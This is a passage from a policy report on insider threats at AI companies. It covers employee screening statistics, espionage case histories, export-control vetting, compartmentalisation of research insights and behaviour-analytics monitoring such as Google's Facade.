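All three examples assume that one person in 1,000 is malicious, but the test in the company example is more accurate than the polygraph in the council's. When set to catch 80 percent of spies, the polygraph wrongly flags 16 percent of innocent people, compared with 5 percent for the company's test. The setting that flags fewer people reduces false alarms to 39 but misses eight of the ten spies. The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

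Malicious insiders may be much rarer than one in 1,000. Taylor and Snow (2010) estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. At a rate of one in 100,000, the company's test would find one malicious person for roughly every 6,250 people it flagged. The estimate can only include known traitors, so the true rate is higher by an unknown amount.

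A company that dismissed everyone its test flagged would lose 250 loyal people to remove four disloyal ones. But a flagged employee is about 16 times as likely to be malicious as one chosen at random, so the 254 are a sensible place to start looking. An investigator who spent one day on each case could finish in about a year. A second check as accurate as the first would leave about 16 people under suspicion, three of them malicious, if the two checks made independent mistakes. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since a large debt or a relative abroad might count against the same person both times.

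A polygraph result can be a reason to investigate an employee, but it should not be treated as proof of guilt or loyalty. Investigators used one well in the case of Harold James Nicholson, a CIA officer. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) recounts that he began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. When he did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995, investigators put him under surveillance and looked into his travel and finances. They arrested him 13 months later with evidence that did not depend on the test. Aldrich Ames, another CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while he was working for Moscow.

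Personality tests have the same weakness. *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* says that the most prevalent personality type in studies of spies is narcissistic and antisocial, but that these traits "relatively rarely" lead anyone to commit malicious acts. A company that screened out arrogant researchers would reject some good ones and probably wouldn't catch any spies.

### What convicted spies wanted and when they turned

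Herbig's study is the fourth in a series from PERSEREC, a research centre that the Defense Department set up after a run of spy arrests in 1985. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences from 1947 onwards and relies on press reports, court records and other open sources.

Money was the only or main motive for 47 of the 74 people who began spying in the 1980s, but for only 25 of the 67 who began between 1990 and 2015. Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, accounted for 24 of the later group, disgruntlement for ten and a wish to please somebody for seven. The change is partly due to the study's later cases including more leaks, export violations and unregistered foreign agents. The coders also had to judge motives from written sources, without interviewing anyone.

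Intelligence writers often reduce the motives for spying to money, ideology, coercion and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces this list to a Soviet defector's memoir. Coercion hardly appears in Herbig's data after 1979. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* analysed 148 American cases up to 1998 and found that most of the spies, 87, had volunteered, while foreign intelligence services had recruited 29. Another 24 were recruited by family or friends, most of whom had themselves volunteered.

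Checking a candidate's finances therefore makes some sense. In 1988, a House intelligence subcommittee criticised the government for failing to screen for "financial vulnerability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Fails to Screen for Those Who Spy for Money, Report Says*. But a credit report shows debt, which is only one reason people want money. Ames had debts, but he later said the money mattered because it showed he "was not a failure". Credit reports may be even less useful at AI companies, because researchers there earn a great deal. Linwei Ding, for example, had a well-paid job at Google and wanted to run his own company.

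Drug and alcohol problems are a similarly poor guide. More than 42 percent of the spies in Fischer's data had abused drugs or alcohol, but abuse was more common among those caught before they passed anything on than among those who succeeded. Screening for it may therefore mostly find the less capable spies.

Evidence on when spies first consider espionage matters more for employers. In the 1980s, US intelligence agencies began interviewing and psychologically assessing convicted spies in a programme called Project Slammer. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project Slammer Interim Report* (1990) found that the spies "almost invariably" first thought of espionage after they had reached a position of trust. The report gives no count and covers only men who were caught.

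Other data support this. By Herbig's figures, 138 of the 209 offenders, about two-thirds, held a security clearance when they began, so they had already passed a government investigation. More than half of those who began after 1989 were 40 or older at the time. Heuer argues in *The Insider Espionage Threat* that a person needs an opportunity, a motive and a way to overcome moral inhibitions or fear of getting caught, and that an event such as a divorce, a lost promotion or a financial crisis then triggers the betrayal. Such an event may happen after the person is hired, and the opportunity comes only with the job.

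Herbig also describes people who were working for a foreign state before they had access to secrets. Cuba's intelligence service recruited Marta Rita Velazquez while she was a graduate student. Velazquez recruited her friend Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and spied for 17 years. Their training in Cuba included practice polygraphs. Another recruit, Walter Kendall Myers, applied for government work on Cuba's instructions and spied for about 30 years.

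Screening before hiring sometimes stops planted candidates. Glenn Shriver, a young American who had taken $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers, applied to join the CIA and lied about his contacts. The agency did not hire him, and in 2011 a court sentenced him to four years in prison. Planted candidates seem to be a small minority, but they can do great damage.

### Checking again after hiring

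If most insiders become a threat only after they join, a single initial check will miss most of them, however thorough it is. Ding had been at Google for about three years before his first alleged upload. The Project Slammer report supported initial screening but recommended more attention to updates and monitoring.

A private employer can repeat a background check with the employee's consent, ideally when someone moves to more sensitive work. It can also ask for a yearly declaration of outside businesses and job offers from abroad. A dishonest employee will lie on the form, but the lie can later serve as evidence, and honest staff are reminded what to report. A repeated check can still pick up events that leave a record, such as an arrest or a new company, and monitoring behaviour at work picks up others.

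Repeating a test also produces more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 5 percent of loyal people each year, and each year's errors are independent, a loyal employee has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, chance of being flagged at least once in five years. Frequent checks are workable only if a flag leads to a discreet and fair review. If it leads to suspension, the company will create grievances among loyal staff, and grievance is one of the motives in Herbig's data.

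### How far the government's experience applies to AI companies

The Cato Institute (2021) distinguishes state espionage, in which the US government is the direct victim, from commercial espionage, in which the victim is a company and the thief may be helping anyone, including a domestic firm. Nearly all the research on spies concerns state espionage. Unlike an officer who sells secrets to Moscow, who has to overcome the idea of being a traitor, an engineer who takes a training method to a start-up may think of it as their own work and may not be disloyal to the United States.

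Most people in the government data had already passed an investigation, so the data underrepresent people whom an investigation would have rejected. AI companies run lighter checks and presumably hire more of these people. They also hire quickly, which gives a planted candidate more chances to get in. For both reasons, screening before hiring is somewhat more valuable to an AI company than the Project Slammer interviews suggest.

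The general pattern probably does carry over, because stress and resentment also occur outside government work, but the rates and mix of motives should not be assumed to be the same. The Department of Homeland Security's *Risks to US Critical Infrastructure from Insider Threat* (2013) named the difficulty of predicting what leads a trusted employee to turn against an employer and the lack of reliable data on insider incidents as the two main obstacles to estimating the risk in private industry. AI companies have published no such data since.

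### Foreign researchers and export law

Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites a count in which 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Many of these people are now US citizens or permanent residents, and the law treats them differently from colleagues on work visas.

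Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa opens a controlled design file in San Francisco, the law treats the file as exported to China. The rule does not apply to citizens, permanent residents, people with refugee status or asylum, or published research.

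AI models complicate the rule because they can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. A foreign employee who tests an unreleased model with questions about weapons might receive such information. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and treated access to a model as an export, requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before releasing Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and ended its own foreign staff's access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, but it could impose similar ones on later models.

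Defence contractors and chip makers have long managed deemed exports through technology control plans, which set out who may reach which controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: commitment from management, physical security, information security, screening of personnel, training and self-evaluation. Just Security argues that AI labs should adopt such plans and record what staff ask their internal models and what the models answer, since a log of opened files would miss information that a model generates. It proposes to match the depth of vetting to the access:

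| Access | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and a search of government watch lists |
| Querying unreleased models, or testing them for weapons or hacking skills | A review of significant contacts with countries of concern |
| Ability to move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire on foreign influence, finances and similar matters, with continuous vetting |

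The middle level borrows from arms export rules, which call for checks on regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business ties there. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi royal tried to recruit Abdulrahman Alfozan. If true, this is the kind of contact such a review is meant to detect.

Some work will still need a licence. The company applies separately for each foreign employee and must keep that person away from the controlled technology until the government decides. Exceptions let citizens of some partner countries see certain technology without a licence, but no such exception covers Chinese citizens. Under the stricter arms rules, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. A lab may therefore have to keep them out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, while leaving them free to do most other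 research.

Companies can also break the law by restricting too much. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers from discriminating by citizenship status against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, and its protection extends to visa holders. A lab that refused to hire anyone born in China would violate Title VII, and export law would not excuse it, because many people born there can lawfully receive controlled technology. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had placed unnecessary burdens on non-citizens it hired. The department sued SpaceX that year for allegedly turning away refugees and people with asylum on export grounds, then dropped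 the case in 2025.

### Exclusion by nationality or vetting of individuals

According to The Information, government officials in 2026 considered barring foreign staff at American labs from the most advanced models, until industry objected. Some evidence supports such a ban. A state can pressure an employee's relatives who live under its control, and Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the country's intelligence work. An American investigator can rarely verify what a candidate did in Beijing or Tehran. *Espionage Against America* (Major and Oleson, 2017) reports that 85 percent of the economic espionage cases charged since 1996 involved Asian countries, most often China. In Fischer's data, 70 percent of the spies recruited by a foreign service had relatives who lived abroad or were foreign nationals. Naturalised citizens make up 34 percent of Herbig's most recent group, about five times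 their share of US citizens.

These figures need careful reading because charges depend on where investigators look as well as on who steals. Fischer also notes that the foreign relative played no part in recruitment in most cases and usually came from a friendly country. Herbig's recent group includes people whose offence was passing unclassified information about immigrant communities to their country of origin, which few people born in the United States could have done.

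Even if the higher risk is real, nationality is a very poor test. Suppose that 2,000 of the company's 5,000 staff are foreign nationals and that each is five times as likely to be malicious as an American colleague. About four of the five malicious employees would then be foreign nationals. Excluding all foreign nationals would remove those four along with nearly 2,000 loyal people, or about 500 for each malicious one. The imperfect test in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 60 people for each malicious one it caught, and nobody had to lose their job over a flag. Exclusion would also leave the fifth malicious employee in place, and colleagues might then think the problem was solved.

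Researchers whom American labs turn away keep working, sometimes in other countries. In 1950 the US government stripped Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, of his security clearance on suspicion of communist sympathies, and in 1955 it let him leave for China. He then led the development of China's ballistic missiles. Chinese programmes now actively recruit AI researchers.

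Vetting individuals costs more, depends on candidates telling the truth about things that are hard to check, and produces false alarms. It can also end up excluding people by nationality. Nearly every researcher from China has continuing contact with Chinese citizens, starting with their parents, so a reviewer who counts contacts will flag almost all of them. Reviewers should instead ask who the contacts are and what they want. An undisclosed stake in a foreign company or repeated approaches from officials is much more informative than a weekly call home. Reviewers can ask American-born staff the same questions, since they may also have foreign investors or debts.

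On this evidence, vetting individuals according to their access is the better policy for most jobs. Barring people by nationality is easier to justify for the few tasks where export law requires it, because labs lose little talent and few people are affected.

The government could help with the part of screening that companies do worst, because its agencies hold information on foreign intelligence officers and front companies that no commercial firm can search. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells defence and intelligence agencies to offer AI companies help with security, including "personnel vetting". Just Security suggests that the agencies keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation on access. The company would then not have to show a candidate a counterintelligence file, but a researcher whom the agency had confused with somebody else might never find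 out why the company withdrew the offer. A workable scheme would need to let candidates appeal to someone who can see the file and is independent of the agency that wrote it.

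## Compartmentalisation: limiting what each person knows

Screening cannot find every disloyal employee, so companies also limit how much any one employee could give away. Under compartmentalisation, employees learn a secret only if their work requires it, however senior or trusted they are. Armies and intelligence services call this rule "need to know". It limits the damage from both careless and disloyal staff, and the company does not have to identify them in advance.

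Compartmentalisation matters mainly for insights, because a company cannot keep them in one locked system as it can model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the method as partly a compromise, in which the company divides up its insights and limits who can access each part. The experts in the study strongly agreed that insights need this kind of protection.

### Setting up a compartment

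The RAND team illustrates the method with an invented AI company. Its researchers have found a training recipe, a combination of techniques and settings that produces a model of a given ability with far less computing power than competitors use. To put the recipe in a compartment, the company would go through six steps:

1. Choose the secret. The strongest candidates are insights that are unusually easy to pass on or that will stay valuable for years.
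2. Draw the boundary. The company writes down which code, documents, systems and topics of conversation belong inside. It might separate research prototypes from finished products, for example, or current capabilities from future plans.
3. List the people. Someone responsible for the compartment approves each name and records the decision, including any temporary exceptions.
4. Brief them. Members learn what they may tell outsiders and how to report a breach, and they sign the project-specific confidentiality agreement described earlier.
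5. Enforce the list in software. The system that controls access reads the list directly, so when somebody removes a name, that person loses the code, the documents and the internal tools together.
6. Review it. The company compares the list with what its systems actually allow, and removes people who have moved to other work.

Setting the boundary of each person's access takes the most judgment. If it is too narrow, staff will need constant exceptions, and if it is too wide, it will hardly limit an insider. Google's limits may have been too wide, since Linwei Ding had access to all seven categories of trade secrets he took, and his job probably did not require all of them.

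### One request at five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then follow one request through their five security levels. Dr Chen, a researcher on the invented company's data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data so her team can decide which data to prioritise.

At ISL1 the company has good passwords and encryption but no compartments. Dr Chen opens the training team's files and reads the whole training recipe, as any other employee could. Anyone who steals one employee's password can read it too.

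At ISL2, only the training team and people with a clear need can open the files. Dr Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. This arrangement depends on managers' judgment and a habit of not sharing by default. It requires few resources, but a senior or persuasive colleague could probably talk their way past it.

At ISL3 the company creates formal compartments and gives each a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents. The training recipe is called ALPINE and the data team's work is called SUMMIT. The list that matches codewords to subjects is itself secret. A member of ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and sends it to SUMMIT through a channel that logs every transfer between compartments. Monitoring software raises an alert because this is the first transfer from ALPINE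 to SUMMIT. An insider who asked one compartment after another for material would leave a visible pattern, even if each request looked reasonable.

At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who took over every SUMMIT server still could not read ALPINE's files. Two members of ALPINE must approve the summary, and a secured transfer system re-encrypts it with SUMMIT's keys. The system also puts a unique mark on Dr Chen's copy so that investigators could trace a leak to it. Her computer tracks any document she makes from the summary and applies the same restrictions.

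At ISL5, nobody in a top compartment belongs to another one, because encryption cannot separate two secrets in one person's memory. Anyone who transfers between them needs a formal review and sometimes has to wait. Dr Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Administrators who are not allowed to see technical content pass on her request, two ALPINE researchers write the summary and a security officer reviews it. Two people must then take part in transferring the summary on a storage device. A foreign intelligence service that wanted secrets from both compartments would have to recruit somebody in each.

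The scenario leaves out some people, such as the person at the company who decides which projects get the most computing power and therefore needs to know what ALPINE can do. The summary is also a weak point, because Dr Chen needs it to be accurate, but the more exactly it describes how efficiency varies with the data, the more it reveals about the recipe. At every level above ISL1, somebody on the training team has to stop work to answer her.

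### How much compartments reduce the loss

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, each with a 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking everything they know. By the formula used earlier for Nevo's 50 employees, the chance that a secret known to *n* of them leaks within the year is

*chance of a leak = 1 − 0.999ⁿ*

A secret that all 1,000 researchers know has about a 63 percent chance of leaking, compared with about 5 percent if only 50 know it.

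A lab can't restrict everything to 50 people, because all 1,000 researchers need to know something. But suppose it has ten equally valuable secrets and divides its staff into ten groups of 100, each of which knows a different secret. The chance that somebody leaks something is still 63 percent, since the lab employs as many people as before, but each leaker can give away only one secret. Each secret has about a 10 percent chance of getting out, so the lab can expect to lose about 10 percent of its secrets in a year instead of 63 percent.

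Real compartments are less tidy than this, and two complications matter in practice:

| Arrangement | People who know each secret | Chance of at least one leak | Expected share of secrets lost | Chance of losing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody knows everything | 1,000 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Ten separate groups | 100 | 63% | 10% | Practically zero |
| Each researcher knows three of the ten secrets | 300 | 63% | 26% | Under 0.1% |
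| Ten separate groups, plus 20 people who know everything | 120 | 64% | 11% | 2% |

If researchers need three secrets each to do their jobs, the lab keeps only about 70 percent of the benefit of compartmentalisation. Adding 20 people who know everything, such as executives and system administrators, barely changes the expected loss, but it brings back a real chance of losing every secret at once, nearly all of it from those 20 people. They should get the most thorough vetting, and the rooms where they talk need the most protection. The recorder that OpenAI found in 2026 was in an executive conference room, where separating projects would have made little difference.

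Like the earlier example, the calculation assumes that people leak independently, but a round of dismissals might anger people in several groups at the same time. If each person's chance of leaking stayed the same, linked leaks would not raise the expected loss, but they would make the lab more likely to lose many secrets together. The formula also leaves out hackers, who might read all ten groups' messages by breaking into one shared chat system. This is why the ISL4 measures include removing shared databases and file systems wherever possible.

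The 0.1 percent is an invented figure, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to think the real one is higher. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that if everyone at a 1,000-person company knows every secret, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and a spy too. If each of the 1,000 people had a nearly 0.5 percent chance of leaking within a year, a leak that year would be 99 percent likely.

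### What AI labs have done

Amodei was explaining how Anthropic, then a company of roughly 150 people, protected what it calls compute multipliers. These are design improvements that make training more efficient and so have the same effect as buying more chips. He said Anthropic had begun, over the previous few months, to limit knowledge of each multiplier to the people who needed it. A very small number of employees could leak all of them and a larger number could leak one, an arrangement much like the last row of the table. He compared the method to that of intelligence agencies and resistance cells. He also said some of the secrets were as short as "a one line equation".

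OpenAI adopted a stricter version, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays Financial Times reporting. The company developed its projects in "tents", and only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or join conversations about it. One such project was o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that members of the o1 team could discuss their work only with colleagues who had access to it.

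SiliconANGLE reported that the tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The same person said that, over time, OpenAI began to give more people access to only the particular things they needed. This suggests that the first boundaries were too coarse, since a researcher who needed one result from o1 had to be admitted to the whole project or do without.

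These accounts come from a chief executive describing his own company's security and from unnamed people close to OpenAI, and neither includes figures on leaks before and after the measures. OpenAI's suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation reportedly sped up its changes, but the tents don't prevent distillation because it needs no insider.

The clearest recent example is the restricted access to the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026. The companies did not say how many people can see the findings. Their published account works like the summary for Dr Chen. Anthropic says the weaknesses lie in the mathematics behind some current encryption and do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies urged everyone to switch to those standards sooner,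 and they plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

An engineer can carry out that switch without knowing what is wrong with the old encryption, so secrecy here does little to hinder defenders. It hinders outside cryptographers more, because they cannot check the findings or judge for themselves how urgent the switch is. The secrecy may not last, because two companies found such weaknesses separately within months of each other, and a third could do the same without any leak. Both companies are adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks of this kind, since a list of authorised people does little good if anyone else can get the answer by asking a model.

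### What compartments did in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, was the largest attempt to compartmentalise scientific work. It employed more than 100,000 people under General Leslie Groves. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed to know and could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors.

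Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosion, from ordinary uranium. In recollections published by the Nuclear Museum, one engineer there said staff never used the word "uranium" and called it "tube alloy" instead. Managers encouraged them to learn everything their own jobs required and discouraged them from learning anything else.

Many scientists objected. J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, insisted on weekly meetings where scientists could discuss problems across the whole project. Groves accepted this as an exception for the senior scientists at one fenced site.

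The policy kept most of the people who built the bomb from learning what they were making until they heard about Hiroshima, and they could not leak a secret they did not know. But it did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the project with a British team, because he was authorised to know the secrets he leaked. He worked first in New York on a method of separating uranium and from 1944 in the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where he helped to work out how to compress the plutonium in a bomb. In 1945 he gave a detailed description of the plutonium bomb to a courier for Soviet intelligence. He confessed in 1950.

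David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, also spied for the Soviet Union. He made parts for the bomb without being told the theory behind it, and the sketches he handed over were much cruder than what Fuchs provided. Need-to-know rules limited what Greenglass could give but hardly affected Fuchs. Stricter rules inside Los Alamos might have kept Fuchs from learning about other parts of the work, but not about the part he was helping to invent.

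### The hazard at Oak Ridge

The same secrecy nearly caused a disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman recounts in *Los Alamos From Below* that staff at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring the uranium-235 in their samples, despite instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, asked to go and see what they were doing. The Army refused at first, because its policy was to keep all information about Los Alamos in one place.

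When Segrè finally went, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified. They saw no reason not to, so he asked, "Won't it explode?"

Army officers knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of purified uranium and that the plant would never hold that much at once, so they concluded that it was safe. But they did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium atoms. Feynman estimated that in water, about a hundredth as much material could start a reaction that would kill people nearby with radiation.

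Physicists at Los Alamos understood slow neutrons but did not know how the plant stored its uranium, and the plant's workers did not know that their way of storing it could be dangerous. Nobody had hidden a warning, because nobody recognised the danger until someone who knew the physics looked at the containers, and the rules had kept that person away.

An Army representative drew the opposite lesson and complained that letting information through had only upset the staff. Oppenheimer had Segrè survey the whole plant. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium the plant could safely keep together, one group working on solutions and the other on dry powder. Feynman later went to Oak Ridge and argued that people could not follow safety rules they did not understand. The Army let him explain how neutrons behave, and engineers redesigned the plant.

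In the cryptography case, anyone can follow the instruction to replace old encryption without knowing the weakness. At Oak Ridge, however, a simple rule about quantities would have failed as soon as somebody poured the material into a different kind of container. Before a company restricts a secret, it should therefore ask whether people outside the compartment can work safely from instructions alone.

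### Slower work and private copies

Feynman also describes how secrecy slowed work at Los Alamos. Young technicians ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and took nine months to finish three problems. Oppenheimer then got permission to tell them about the bomb. They began to work nights, invented better procedures and finished nine problems in the next three months.

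That is nine times as fast, but the explanation can't account for all of the improvement, because Feynman had also just taken charge of the group. He told the story some 30 years later in an entertaining talk, so the figures may be inexact. Still, people who know the purpose of their work plausibly find better ways to do it. An AI engineer who receives a list of settings without the reasons behind them may run the job correctly without noticing that a better setting exists.

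Teams that cannot see one another's results also repeat one another's failures. If three teams each spend $500,000 on computing power to test the same failed idea because none of them may tell the others, the lab has wasted $1 million, since one test would have been enough. Failed experiments are especially likely to stay inside a compartment, since nobody outside knows to ask about them.

People find ways around tiresome rules. After the war, one official had to decide which Los Alamos documents the government could release. According to Feynman, the official got tired of running to the guarded vault where they were held, so he had every document copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his own rooms. Feynman guessed that the combination would be a mathematical constant and opened a cabinet with the first digits of *e*. All nine had the same combination. A researcher who keeps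 a private folder of useful results from several compartments, because each request takes a week, creates the same problem. A review that only compares official lists with official systems will not find the folder.

### Safety staff who cannot see what they assess

Employees who judge whether an AI company's model is dangerous often need to know how their colleagues trained it. In the same 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that developers should never train a model on the results of interpretability tests, which examine what happens inside it. If they did, the tests would no longer work as an independent check. If a training team in a closed compartment did this anyway, perhaps without realising why it mattered, evaluators outside would see excellent results and have no way to know they were meaningless.

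Secrecy also weakens the reporting channels described earlier. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, but they can't report a risk they don't know about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, as an example, separating general innovations from those specific to potentially dangerous capabilities. That boundary makes sense as a protection against theft, but it would also close off the work that safety staff most need to examine.

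A company can place one or two safety reviewers inside each compartment, where they see everything and report their conclusions without revealing the methods. In the lab with ten groups of 100, adding two reviewers to each group would raise the chance that any given secret leaks only from about 9.5 percent to 9.7 percent. But a reviewer who sees only one compartment would miss a danger like the one at Oak Ridge, which could be recognised only by combining knowledge from two places.

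That requires a few reviewers who can see across all the compartments. Adding five such reviewers to the small group who know everything would raise the chance of losing every secret at once by about 0.5 percentage points a year. A lab that already lets 20 executives and administrators see everything can hardly argue that five safety reviewers are too many, and it can vet them as strictly as the executives.

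### Where the experts disagreed

The experts in the RAND study agreed on what belongs at ISL1 and ISL2, where compartmentalisation means little more than being discreet. Formal compartments at ISL3 begin to impose noticeable constraints. Measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration or company culture were highly controversial, and ISL5 has many of them. Staff at that level would have to work in a single compartment, could not work remotely on insights, would need approval for some travel and might have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the single-compartment rule particularly hard for AI companies, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

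Experts who stressed the need for strong security and those who stressed its expense generally agreed that it was needed and would be very expensive. They disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost for a particular company.

A rough calculation can show when compartments are worth their cost. Suppose they slow a lab's research by 10 percent, so that after a year it is about 1.2 months behind where it would have been. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, the lab will need about 11 percent more computing power to get the same result. That adds $110 million to the cost of $1 billion of training. In the example with ten separate groups, compartments reduced the expected loss of secrets from 63 percent to 10 percent. At that rate, they would pay for themselves if the ten secrets together were worth more than about $200 million to the lab.

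The 10 percent slowdown is a guess, and the calculation assumes that all of the lab's progress comes from its own research, although some comes from published work that compartments do not slow. With a slowdown of 30 percent, the secrets would have to be worth nearly $700 million. This favours strict compartments for the few insights that would save a competitor a lot of money, and informal discretion for the many that competitors will soon find for themselves. The calculation also counts only the lab's own money. If a stolen insight helped somebody build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on other people, so a lab that considered only its own finances would protect that insight too little.

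## Monitoring, departures and counterintelligence

Some people can access even the most closely held secret, and a company can learn that one of them is misusing it only by monitoring what people do. Large companies see far more odd behaviour than theft, so someone has to decide which cases to investigate, how quietly, and when to revoke a colleague's access.

### From a first signal to a decision

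If an engineer on a lab's data team opens 40 documents about another team's training method over two evenings, an analyst might spot this in an access log, monitoring software might raise an alert, or a colleague might mention that the engineer has been asking odd questions. Colleagues notice things that software misses, such as sudden bitterness about a promotion, but they often keep quiet. A 2003 study by PERSEREC, the Defense Department research centre, found that staff would report behaviour clearly linked to security but were reluctant to report a co-worker's personal troubles.

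An analyst then triages the alert by looking for an innocent explanation, such as a new project, a request from a manager, or teammates who opened the same files that week. Analysts should close most alerts at this stage, within minutes and without anyone contacting the engineer.

If no explanation turns up, an investigator, an employment lawyer and someone from human resources open a discreet inquiry. They preserve the logs first, because a thief who learns of the inquiry may delete evidence. They also search well beyond the event that prompted the inquiry, which Google failed to do when it first questioned Linwei Ding. They tell the engineer's manager only if they need to, since the manager might warn the engineer or, if the engineer is innocent, still treat them differently for years.

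The team does not need to be sure of guilt before restricting access. Let *p* be the chance that the engineer is stealing, *L* the loss that a restriction would prevent, and *C* the cost of restricting an innocent person. Restricting access makes sense when

*p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)*

If the possible loss is $10 million and pausing the engineer's access for a week costs $20,000 in lost work and goodwill, a 0.2 percent chance of guilt justifies the pause. If wrongly dismissing the engineer would cost $2 million, the chance of guilt must be at least 17 percent to justify dismissal on cost alone, and a fair decision would require a much higher chance. These figures are invented, but they show why a lab should be quick to pause access and slow to dismiss. At the 0.2 percent threshold, 499 of every 500 people whose access the lab paused would be innocent, so the pause has to be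 short, paid and invisible to colleagues. It should also begin before the first interview, because a guilty employee will then realize that time is running out.

American companies generally have no duty to report the theft of their own trade secrets, although those with classified contracts must report suspicious contacts. Police can search a home or obtain records from a private account, which a company cannot do, but a company that reports a theft loses control of the timing and may see its secret discussed in court. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives call that help one-sided.

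### How software picks out unusual behaviour

Behaviour analytics software learns what each person normally does and flags deviations. RAND places it at ISL3. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented example, a system that Google has run since 2018.

Each time somebody opens a document, a database table or an internal website, Facade produces two lists of numbers. One represents the person, based on their role, team, projects and meetings. The other represents the file, based on who has opened it before. Google trains the system so that the two lists point in similar directions when the event is ordinary. The anomaly score is the cosine distance between them,

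*score = 1 − cos θ*

where *θ* is the angle between the lists. If the engineer on the data team never meets the people who normally read those 40 documents, the angle is wide and the score is high.

Google has too few known thefts to train Facade on, so it uses logs of ordinary activity. It creates the suspicious examples by pairing people with files in combinations that never occurred in those logs.

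Because thieves are so rare, such a system is usable only if its false-alarm rate is very low. Kantchelian and colleagues calculate that at a company with 10 million events a day, a rate of 0.1 percent would produce 10,000 false alerts daily, and analysts would soon ignore them. Their target was ten investigations a day. They report a rate as low as 0.0003 percent for single events, which would reduce the 10,000 alerts to 30. When Facade scores all of a person's activity together, it wrongly flags fewer than 0.01 percent of people per day, or under ten people in a workforce of 100,000.

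Facade misses more real attacks as a result, a trade-off its designers accept as necessary. They tested it on simulated attacks mixed into real activity, so its success against real thieves is uncertain. They do say it uncovered several unsuspected malicious events in its first weeks. Facade also discards an alert when several people with similar colleagues opened similar files at about the same time, on the assumption that they share a project. A group of thieves on one team could avoid detection this way.

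A bigger weakness is that the method flags behaviour that is unusual for someone's role. Facade was running throughout Ding's uploads, but his job gave him access to the files he took, so his reading of them may have looked normal.

When everyone has a reason to open the same repository, an analyst can learn very little from a record that someone opened it. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries Reuters' reporting. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

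### Other ways to catch or trace a leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place the main detection measures at ISL3 and ISL4. The last column lists the most obvious failures, and no study has measured how often each occurs at an AI company.

| Measure | RAND level | How it helps | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour analytics | ISL3 | Flags activity that is unusual for the person | Misses theft of files the person normally uses |
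| Data-loss prevention | ISL3 | Scans outgoing transfers and blocks sensitive material | Misses phone photographs, retyped text and disguised formats |
| Marked documents | ISL3 for watermarks, ISL4 for a unique mark per user or team | Links a leaked copy to its recipient | Fails if the leaker paraphrases, or if the copy never surfaces |
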